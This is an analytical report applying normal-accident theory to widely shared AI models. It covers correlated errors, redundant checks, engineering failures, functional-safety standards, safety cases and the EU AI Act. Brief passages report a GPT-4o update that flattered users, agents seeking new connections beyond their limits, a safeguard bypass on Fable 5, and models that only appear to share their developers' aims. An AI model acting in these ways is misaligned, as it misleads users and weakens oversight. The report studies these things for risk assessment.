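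Even without a shared trigger, the number of deployments matters. *Accidents, Normal* points out that hundreds of chemical plants had the potential for a disaster like the one at Bhopal in India, where a gas release killed at least 4,000 people, but only one plant had such a disaster. It also reports that the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad, but the other necessary conditions, such as the wind direction and a large population nearby, never coincided. A fault in a widely used model is likewise present in thousands of deployments with different conditions. Most of them will come to no harm, but an assessor who inspects ten typical ones could easily miss the exception.

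### Whether the deployments form a system

Separate things can share a part without forming one system. All cars of one type have the same brakes, and the maker may have to recall them, but a brake failure in one car does not affect the others. Similarly, companies that download a model's weights and run them on their own machines all get the model's faults, but each decides when to install a new version.

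Many companies instead send their requests to servers run by the model's developer or a cloud provider. These shared servers connect the deployments. The developer can change the model for everyone at once, an outage stops everyone, and a surge of work from some customers can slow the service for the rest. This arrangement resembles a power grid, which has its own point on Perrow's chart. Perrow's example of the agencies that fought over the contaminated building in Binghamton also suggests that one system can include several organisations. It is therefore reasonable to give the supplier and its customers a joint position on the chart, in addition to each deployment's own.

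The larger system of deployments that share a model has a common-mode connection, the model itself, and customers have only indirect information about what the supplier is doing. But it has few feedback loops, since one law firm's summary does not alter another's, so it probably belongs somewhere in the middle of the interaction axis. Its coupling depends on how fast a change reaches everyone, whether another supplier can do the same job, and how quickly users can switch.

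### Three failures of shared software

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its software, which runs deep inside Windows, and the computers that received it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already reached about 8.5 million machines. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Withdrawing the update did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete a file.

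On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Users received both the update and its reversal without installing anything. Nothing had crashed, so they could recognise the problem only from the answers. Developers whose products used a fixed, dated version of the model did not receive the update.

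In the third case, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, released three days earlier, and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complying meant disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, and disputed that the method was serious enough to justify the order. Customers therefore lost Fable 5 for all uses because of a concern about one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, with a cap on the use included in subscriptions, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access To July 19 Amid User Backlash* (2026).

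| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | GPT-4o, 2025 | Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | An update crashed computers | An update made the model too agreeable | The supplier switched the model off |
| **How users could tell** | The computer stopped | The answers seemed odd | The service stopped |
| **Time until the supplier began to reverse it** | 78 minutes | 3 days | 19 days |
| **What users had to do** | Repair machines by hand | Nothing, unless they had acted on bad advice | Use another model or wait |

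In all three cases the change spread faster than most users could have responded, which is a sign of tight coupling. The recoveries were very different. CrowdStrike reversed its change the fastest, but its customers had the most work to do because the fault had disabled the machines that needed the repair. OpenAI could restore the old model centrally.

Fable 5 was unavailable the longest, but its users could turn to Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted had stayed online. A company whose scaffold could call Opus 4.8 could have moved its work the same evening. The suspension was also a mild test of coupling, because few companies can have come to depend on a model that had been on sale for three days. To judge the coupling, an investigator would need to know how many customers switched, how long it took them, and how well their products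 worked afterwards.

Anthropic extended the Fable 5 access included in paid plans several times, by a few days at a time, and in July some subscribers complained about the short notice. According to The Free Press Journal, they welcomed the extra access but wanted a long-term plan. A substitute is more useful to a company if it knows in advance when it will need one.

### Users who can switch or wait

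A defender of separate ratings could reply that most users of a shared model remain loosely coupled. A law firm that reads its summaries the next morning loses little if the model is down for an afternoon. A freight company can send complaints to its clerks or to another supplier's model. If most customers are like this, the model's failure will inconvenience thousands of organisations without seriously harming many of them, even if it affects them all at once.

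This is a good reply for outages, but a substitute needs spare capacity. If a popular model's customers all switch on one evening, some other supplier's servers have to handle their requests. Anthropic has said that it intends to make Fable 5 a permanent part of its subscriptions once it has enough computing capacity, so we can't assume that suppliers have capacity to spare. The clerks may also have left, and a company that switches models may have to test its product again.

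The reply is weaker when the model keeps running but gives wrong answers. Customers notice an outage quickly, but a model that approves slightly too many refunds from one region may run for months before an accountant notices. Until then, customers don't know to switch away from it, and even refunds held until midnight would become final. The same group of customers can therefore be loosely coupled when the model stops and tightly coupled when it makes subtle errors.

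Switching to another model also helps only if that model does not make the same mistake. The same problem arises within a single deployment when a company uses one model to check another.

### Two checks with a shared cause

Engineers install two pumps so that one can take over if the other fails, but a flood could stop both. In the 1970s, the American engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to allow for this in nuclear plants, now called the beta-factor model. Applied to checks instead of pumps, let *q* be the probability that a check misses an error, and let *β* (beta) be the share of its misses whose cause also defeats the other check. The remaining misses are independent. The probability that both checks miss the same error is then approximately

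*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)².

Suppose the freight company has two checks on its refunds, and each misses 1 per cent of errors. If they are independent, *β* is zero and both miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the errors, or one in 10,000. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, the calculation has two parts:

- shared misses: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- independent misses: (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081

The total is 0.001081, so about eleven errors in 10,000 now get past both checks, up from one, although neither check has become worse.

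Nearly all of these errors come from the shared part, which more checks of the same kind can't reduce. A third check would change the second part to (0.9 × 0.01)³ and lower the total only from 0.108 to 0.100 per cent. With two checks, halving *β* to 0.05 would lower the total to 0.059 per cent. The company would therefore gain more from making its two checks less alike than from adding a third.

Now suppose that one copy of the model proposes each refund and a second copy reviews it. The copies have the same weights, so whatever misleads the first is likely to mislead the second, and a *β* of 0.1 is probably too low. With a *β* of 0.6, both would miss about 0.6 per cent of errors, so the second copy would catch only four in ten of the errors the first missed, and with a *β* of 1 it would catch none.

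Two copies of a model with identical weights can still make different mistakes. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, and the reviewer may find it easier to spot a bad refund than to decide the claim from scratch. The company can also give the reviewer different evidence, such as the parcel's recorded weight. But *β* is hard to estimate in advance. Engineers can estimate it for pumps from decades of maintenance records, which don't exist for a model released last month.

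McDermid and colleagues think that letting one AI system vouch for the safety of another ("AI guarding AI") is prone to common mode failures unless the two are different models trained on different data. Even different models are likely to have similar limitations if they learned from the same data.

A second check can also make the first one worse. *Accidents, Normal* mentions the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that redundancies may do more harm than good. For example, a clerk at the freight company who knows that a second model has approved every refund may stop looking at the tracking records. The beta-factor model doesn't account for this, because its *q* stays the same when someone adds a check.

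### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest measurement. It uses models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, and covers the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

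Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who switched from one to the other to avoid a fault might well have found the same fault in the new model.

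Some of this agreement may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same mistake, which would also make accurate models look more alike. Some questions have one especially plausible wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for such options by using the other models' wrong answers to estimate how much agreement to expect on each question. Only agreement beyond that level suggests that two models are unusually alike.

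These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas *β* measures how often a cause that defeats one also defeats the other. The percentages still matter for checking, because a company that compares two models' answers will notice an error if their wrong answers differ, but not if they match. Kim and colleagues saw this problem when they used models to mark each other's answers. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them, and some markers especially overrated models from their own company.

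A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best of them alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a correct answer loses the vote when too few models choose it. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors. The weaker models probably contributed too, since their votes counted as much as the best model's.

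The results are similar for tasks without a list of options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It puts the typical correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Leaving out questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made almost no difference.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) comes closest to the case of one model checking its own copy. It had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, with three styles of instruction. Programs from the same model failed together more often than programs from different models, and voting achieved less than half the improvement it would have if failures had been independent. The style of instruction made a negligible difference.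 If this also holds for refunds, the freight company would gain more from a second model than from giving the second copy new instructions, though less than from an independent check.

### When everyone takes the same advice

A shared model can also make a group worse off when nothing fails. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either human. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if both used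 humans.

Two firms choosing from the same candidates can do worse by sharing an algorithm that is only somewhat more accurate than their human evaluators, because they lose a second opinion. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second always gets the algorithm's second choice. If they use separate evaluators who disagree about who is best, the second firm gets its own evaluator's first choice. The argument assumes that this person is better on average than a second choice, and that a firm does better when a less accurate rival has picked before it. When the algorithm is much better than the humans, its accuracy outweighs these advantages and both firms should use it.

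The losses in their examples are small. In one case with three candidates, the average quality of the people hired is about 4 per cent lower than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms, each firm's average benefit falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) shows that when no firm can gain by changing its own source of advice, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of sources. This holds for any number of firms and sources. The proof compares the two outcomes. If at least half the value in the best outcome comes from people whom other firms have already hired in the actual one, the actual total is at least half the best. Otherwise, at least half comes from people who are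 still free when their firm's turn comes. Each firm could then do at least that well by changing its source, and since none can gain by changing, the firms must already be doing that well.

The limit holds only if no candidate has a negative value and the advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the second condition fails badly enough, the loss has no limit. A shared bias could break that condition. For example, the health care model that underestimated Black patients' needs may often have ranked a sicker Black patient below a healthier white one.

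Sharing a model can harm the people being judged as well as the firms. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) study people who get a bad outcome from every organisation they deal with. Their measure is the actual share of such people divided by the share expected if the organisations decided independently. For example, if two employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of applicants, independent decisions would lead both to wrongly reject the same 1 per cent. If the actual figure were 4 per cent, the score would be 4.

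The first experiment compared models trained on the same records with models trained on separate records from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, but sharing records usually increased the number of people whom every model failed. Auditing each model's accuracy separately would not have revealed this increase.

Bommasani and colleagues got mixed results when they tested shared general-purpose models. In a test with photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared one concentrated their errors on the same people less than models trained from scratch did. In tests with text, the concentration was greatest when the shared weights were left unchanged, but changing less than a tenth of a per cent of them had about the same effect as changing all of them. The number of weights that two products share is therefore a poor predictor of how similar their mistakes will be. The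 models were small by current standards, and the researchers adapted them by further training or by adding a simple classifier. Many products today use a model's weights unchanged and differ only in their scaffolds, which is closer to the case with the greatest concentration.

Systems can produce similar outcomes even when they don't share a model. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined nine commercial systems, three each for images, speech and text, on 11 datasets. In every setting, all three systems failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

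Kim and colleagues simulated what this could mean for job applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of the same pool. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used the same model, the figure would be 75 per cent, because they would all pick the same people. Some applicants may deserve to be rejected everywhere, so not all of this is error. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, those who found jobs liked them better when all the firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from.

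### Perrow on software

In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow argued that societies should break up dangerous concentrations of hazardous materials, people and economic power. He included Microsoft's dominance in operating systems among these, since much critical infrastructure had come to rely on the same product. He also objected to how closely Microsoft had integrated the product's parts, which gave a fault more ways to spread, and he preferred modular designs.

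Integration and concentration are separate complaints. Integration affects the product's own interactions, so a rating of one installation can reflect it. Concentration depends on how many organisations use the product, which cannot be determined from a single installation. CrowdStrike's failure involved both, because its software ran deep inside each machine and in many important organisations.

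The remedies are harder to apply to AI models. Engineers can't easily divide a model's weights into modules, and models from different suppliers are less independent than they appear if they make the same mistakes. But some checks don't depend on a model. The bank's 50-dollar limit is one, though it would allow an unjustified 40-dollar refund. To catch that, the freight company still needs a clerk to check the tracking record or someone to look for the parcel in the warehouse.

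## How safety engineers rate a part before its system is known

The supplier of a widely used model can't inspect thousands of deployments, yet customers want to know how safe the model is before they build with it. Makers of chips and engines have the same problem. In three well-known cases, engineers relied too much on a part's record in an earlier system.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded less than a minute into its flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the loss to guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The software included a routine that aligned the guidance unit before launch and, on Ariane 4, kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. Ariane 5 didn't need the routine,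 but the project kept it because the software worked well.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to that speed became too large for the 16 bits the program had set aside for it. The guidance unit reported a fault and shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit, which had the same hardware and software, had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

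The engineers had found seven variables at risk of this kind of error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, because they believed those three could not get too large. That was true of the horizontal variable on Ariane 4. But the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

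*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists Ariane 5 among the failures that Perrow called normal accidents. It fits Perrow's definition of a system accident fairly well, although an investigator could call it a component failure accident because a single design error led to everything else in a predictable sequence. Shutting down a faulty unit is sensible when the fault is random and the backup is healthy. Here it led to the loss of the rocket because the backup ran the same software, and nobody had considered the shutdown rule and the shared software together.

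### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated tumours with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe how its maker, AECL, reused software routines from earlier machines, including the Therac-20. The Therac-20 could work without its computer, which only added convenience, and it had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent unsafe use of the beam. AECL did not carry all of these interlocks over to the Therac-25, and relied more on the software.

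The Therac-20 contained the software error implicated in the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas. Its interlocks prevented injuries, so nobody recognised the error until after the Therac-25 accidents. The older machine's good safety record was therefore partly due to its interlocks. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

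Removing interlocks tightened the coupling, because separate hardware no longer stopped a software error from reaching the patient. The interactions within the software were also complex, since several tasks shared memory without proper coordination and the result could depend on which one accessed it first. But if the software is treated as a single part, that part failed and had no backup, which is closer to a component failure accident.

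AECL's conduct also counts against calling this a system accident, since Perrow reserved the term for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe. After the first Tyler overdose, in March 1986, the company said that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no earlier accidents, although a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, had notified it of one the previous July. Leveson and Turner call most accidents system accidents, but they mean only that technical and organisational causes combine.

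### The 737 MAX

Boeing defended the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that can push an aircraft's nose down, by citing the software's record on the KC-46 tanker. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing developed MCAS for the MAX because the plane's larger engines and their placement affected its stability. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Aerospace America reported that Boeing had connected MCAS to only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the airflow, and that false readings from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down in both crashes.

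Boeing carried MCAS's reputation over from the tanker to the 737 MAX, although MCAS itself had changed, as had the aircraft, sensors and crew around it. A press report, *Before 737 MAX, Boeing’s Flight-Control System Included Key Safeguards*, describes the earlier version as better protected. InsuranceNewsNet's *The inside story of MCAS* says the first version for the MAX acted only when both the angle and the G-force reached set thresholds, but this version was changed during flight testing.

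Bloomfield and Rushby list the MAX alongside Ariane 5, but the MAX fits Perrow's definition less well because people at Boeing had seen the danger. DeFazio and Larsen, two committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, quote a Boeing engineer who asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the condition "catastrophic". Boeing employees acting on behalf of the aviation regulator knew of this result but did not pass it on.

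The pilots had much less information than Boeing's engineers. The Eno Center for Transportation notes that the two pilots' instruments showed different angles, and the alert meant to warn of this disagreement did not work on most MAX aircraft. So the interactions were probably complex for the crew, though a Boeing engineer could have drawn the sequence in advance. Perrow's definition refers to both designers and operators, so the crashes are better described as component failure accidents with a badly informed crew.

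### A part with stated assumptions

Lions recommended that every mission-critical device come with a "declaration of limitation", a statement of the restrictions that follow from its design. The car industry has a more formal version in ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. The standard's tenth part (ISO 2012) has a clause on the "safety element out of context", which Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines as a safety-related element that its maker does not develop for a specific product. According to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, makers needed this option because they often did not know which vehicle a part would go into or what it would have to work with.

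The process has five steps:

1. The supplier assumes a typical use, the hazards it could involve and the safety goals that follow.
2. The supplier designs, analyses and tests the part against those assumptions.
3. The supplier writes a safety manual that lists them, including limits on timing, connections and the environment, and any protection that the rest of the vehicle must provide.
4. The integrator, who builds the part into a vehicle, checks every assumption against the real design.
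5. If an assumption is false, engineers work out whether the difference matters. If it does, they change either the vehicle's design or the part.

The first three steps follow Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), and the fourth comes from Embitel, an engineering company. The fourth step is mandatory. Microchip tells integrators that they must fulfil all the listed assumptions.

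A safety manual for Ariane's guidance unit might have needed only one line, giving the highest safe horizontal speed. A manual for the Therac-20's software would have needed to say that separate hardware must block a wrong beam. That would have been harder to write, because the hardware interlocks hid the software error and the programmers may not have known how much they relied on the interlocks. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines, so he would have had no reason to look for a manual.

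McDermid and colleagues also find the method difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker could fit one motor to each wheel, one to each front wheel plus one to the rear axle, or motors at the rear only. The supplier had to analyse every arrangement, which McDermid and colleagues found more complex than analysing one actual design.

### Ratings for parts and ratings for functions

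IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, separates what an engineer can claim for a part from what depends on the whole arrangement. It starts from a safety function, such as shutting off the gas when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The function receives a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give the values for functions that act only when needed:

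| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose the pressure sensor fails 0.5 per cent of the time, the controller 0.05 per cent and the shut-off valve 2 per cent. The function needs all three, so it fails about 2.55 per cent of the time and reaches only SIL 1. The controller's own failure rate is in the SIL 3 range, but a supplier who advertised "SIL 3 safety" on that basis would mislead a buyer whose valve was this unreliable.

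These figures describe random failures, such as a worn valve. Design mistakes need a separate rating because every copy of a part has them from the start. For these, IEC 61508 gives a part a "systematic capability", also from 1 to 4, which expresses how confident engineers can be that its design is sound enough for a function at the corresponding level. The rating applies only to a specified function, and only if the integrator follows the part's safety manual. Two parts together can count as one level higher if their design faults are sufficiently independent. Ariane 5's two guidance units would not have qualified, because they ran the same program.

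A systematic capability is therefore a rating that a part can keep when it is moved from one system to another. Perrow similarly compared jet and piston engines without naming an aircraft. But a general-purpose model would have difficulty qualifying even for this rating. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that high confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present.

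Testing can't easily establish a very low failure rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million consecutive uses without a failure. A freight company with a thousand refund claims a day would need more than eight years to run that many. The claims would also have to resemble future ones, and the count would start again whenever the supplier changed the model.

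### The kind of AI and the kind of use

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, applies functional safety to AI by crossing two classifications. The first sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody knows a set of methods that would be sufficient. The second classification is about use, illustrated here with a chemical plant:

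| Level of use | Relation to the safety function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The AI is part of it | A model decides when to open a relief valve |
| B | Engineers use the AI to develop it | A model writes the valve controller's software |
| C | The AI is outside it but can affect it | A model sets the production rate, which changes how often the pressure rises |
| D | The AI is kept apart and cannot affect it | A model drafts the staff newsletter |

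Levels A and B each have two subdivisions, depending on whether the AI can make decisions automatically.

A large language model would probably be in Class III for most safety functions. That would rule it out for the relief valve but not for the newsletter, where safety depends on the separation and the class hardly matters. The same weights could be used at all four levels in one plant, so the level changes with the deployment while the class mostly stays the same.

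This comes close to splitting a position on Perrow's chart into a part that stays the same from system to system and a part that changes. The class reflects how well engineers understand the technology, which is one of Perrow's marks of complexity. The level reflects what the AI's output can affect. Neither measures slack, so the valve model would be at level A whether the tank took a day or ten seconds to overheat.

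### A specimen statement for one model

A supplier of a general-purpose model could copy the car industry and publish a statement of assumed uses. In this invented example, the statement covers drafting documents and proposing small refunds. It excludes controlling machinery, medical decisions and changes to software that customers are using. Within the covered uses, it sets these conditions:

| Subject | What the supplier assumes | What voids the statement |
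|---|---|---|
| Delay | The operator can reverse every action for at least twice as long as it needs to notice and stop a run of errors | The operator shortens the delay, or has never measured the time it needs |
| Human review | Reviewers see the original evidence and catch at least nine in ten errors planted as a test | The scaffold approves requests by itself, or reviewers catch fewer |
| Permissions | Software that the model cannot change limits each action and each day's total | The model gains a new tool, or can edit its limits or logs |
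| Version | The operator has tested this version of the model in its own scaffold | The model or the scaffold changes without a new test |

The first freight company, whose bank processes refunds at midnight, needed three hours to stop the unjustified refunds, so the statement requires six. A refund made at 2 p.m. leaves ten hours before midnight, but one made at 9 p.m. leaves only three, and any refund made after 6 p.m. breaks the condition. The company could hold its evening refunds for the next night's processing. Nobody would have noticed this gap from the afternoon's events, when the slow bank seemed to provide plenty of slack.

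The second company, whose payments go out within seconds, fails the same condition, and even a four-hour hold would be too short. The supplier's margin of two is arbitrary, but some margin is reasonable because the next fault may be harder to spot than 200 bad refunds an hour. At the law firm, planted errors would show when the solicitors had stopped reading the letters. The statement does not cover the travel company's coding agent.

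A deployment that meets these conditions will be fairly loosely coupled. The statement therefore marks out the part of the chart where the supplier is prepared to say its evidence applies, but it doesn't give the model a position.

Unlike a microcontroller in a car, an AI agent may look for new connections, as OpenAI's agents did, and this could make one of the supplier's assumptions false. The operator would therefore have to test each limit on permissions instead of only reading the configuration.

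### Whether a general-purpose model has a bounded domain

Engineers assess a self-driving car for its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. A general-purpose model has no such domain, since customers buy it to use for almost anything. Khlaaf and Myers West write that there is no standard way to assess "general" safety, and that trying to do so would make risk evaluation intractable. They compare AI with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for a "generic" vehicle. They are writing about military systems, but the argument applies equally to civilian ones.

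McDermid and colleagues use the example of a humanoid robot to show why the setting matters. In a care home, the robot must limit the force it uses on frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach it.

The objection to the specimen statement is that a supplier that lists only two uses has not assessed a general-purpose model, while one that lists many faces the electric motor's problem on a much larger scale. Ten optional tools alone allow 1,024 combinations.

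The supplier can accept the first half of this objection. A statement that covers only two uses still helps companies that use the model in those ways, as long as nobody takes it as a rating of other uses. Khlaaf and Myers West also call for assessments of specific uses. Their objection rules out an unconditional rating of the model, but not a conditional one.

A harder problem is that even a single use may have no clear boundary. A car can measure its speed and the rain to check whether it is within its assumed conditions, but a model that handles complaints about parcels may receive one containing a legal threat, a joke or an instruction aimed at the model. Deciding whether that complaint falls within the assumed use may take as much judgement as answering it.

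Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way around this called the dependability perspective. Engineers surround the AI with simpler "guards" that they can verify, and trust the AI as little as possible, instead of trying to prove that it behaves well. They have long used similar methods for what they call "software of uncertain pedigree". The bank's refusal to pay more than 50 dollars is such a guard, and it works for any complaint, however strange. The supplier then needs to bound only what the model can do, not everything customers might write to it.

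But a guard has to recognise an error, and the bank's limit can't detect an unjustified refund of 40 dollars. Bloomfield and Rushby meet the same problem with self-driving cars, where a guard needs AI to see other vehicles. They suggest, among other things, layering different kinds of guard and dividing the operating domain into very small ones. For general-purpose AI they rely more on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure. Resilience suits a refund desk, which can absorb some losses and correct them, but they caution that it doesn't directly apply where failure would be irreversible.

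They also warn that engineers often draw a system's boundary too narrowly, and that an AI's ability to use language can embed it in its surroundings more deeply than anyone expects. If the refund agent promised a customer 500 dollars in its apology, the bank's limit would block the payment, but the agent would still have made the promise.

### Safety cases that connect a model to its use

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have recently begun to adapt them to the most capable general-purpose models.

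McDermid and colleagues describe two arguments from this work that apply to different ranges of deployments. An "inability" argument is that a model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. If it succeeds, it holds for every deployment, and a deployment's position on Perrow's chart no longer matters for that outcome. But this argument gets harder to support as models become more capable. A "control" argument is that existing measures will prevent the outcome, so it holds only where those measures are in place.

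Feakins and colleagues criticise most of these safety cases for starting too late, after the developer has finished the model. The developer then tests it and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad. They compare this with aircraft, which they say are safe because of careful decisions throughout the design, not because they didn't crash during tests. They also object to making a separate case for each stage, such as initial training, because the stages affect one another. They suggest that a more capable model is more likely to need a safe organisation around it, whereas some earlier work treated organisational arguments as relevant mainly to weaker systems.

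Their own case study covers two hazards: a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, and one that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tries to connect development and use by following the risk from one to the other. But it relies on theoretical sketches rather than a working product, and both hazards begin with the model's properties. McDermid and colleagues come closer to the deployer's perspective when they raise, as a research question, whether knowing a language model's limitations could inform the safety analysis of a ship that uses it to plan voyages.

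The freight company and the model's supplier would each write part of a combined safety case. The supplier might argue that the model wrongly approves no more than 1 per cent of claims like those the supplier tested. The company would then argue that its delay, limits and reviewers keep the resulting losses small. The supplier's figure depends on accurate tracking records, but the specimen statement doesn't list that assumption. When the scanners marked late parcels as lost, the model could have handled every record correctly and still approved 200 unjustified refunds an hour. A six-hour delay would have protected the company anyway, because it also works against mistakes that neither the supplier nor the company thought to list.

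## What AI law classifies, and what the chart would change

The supplier of a model and the company that deploys it would each write part of a safety case, because each knows things the other doesn't. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides responsibility in a similar way. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act applies to suppliers of both general-purpose AI models and AI systems. An AI system in this sense has at least a scaffold, so it is roughly what this report calls a deployment.

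Each of the Act's categories applies to a model, a system or a use, so lawmakers had to decide where the risk lies. Anyone placing AI on Perrow's chart must make the same decision, though none of the Act's categories is a position on the chart.

### Categories for models

The Act's basic category for models is the general-purpose AI model. Since August 2025, suppliers of new models have had to document them and tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do.

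A stricter category covers models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on a model. Suppliers of these models must also test for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

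For a language model, engineers usually estimate this number as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would need about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is just over the threshold. GPT-3, trained on about 300 billion tokens, needed roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. A supplier can argue that a model above the threshold has no systemic risk, and the European Commission can add a model below it.

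The amount of training is a rough guide to capability, but it isn't one of Perrow's marks of complexity and has nothing to do with coupling. It is also the same wherever a company uses the weights. The Act comes closer to Perrow in its criteria for adding smaller models. One criterion is reach, which the Act presumes is large once the supplier has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This gives some weight to the model's role as a common-mode connection, though a count of users does not show how many could switch to something else.

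### Categories for systems

A general-purpose AI system is a product that is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes, such as a chat assistant that a supplier sells to any business. The category matters mainly because the Act's strictest rules for permitted systems depend on what a product is for, which is hard to say when it has many uses.

Those rules apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Or it can have a use listed in the Act's third annex, which covers eight areas, including employment, policing, border control and access to essential services such as credit.

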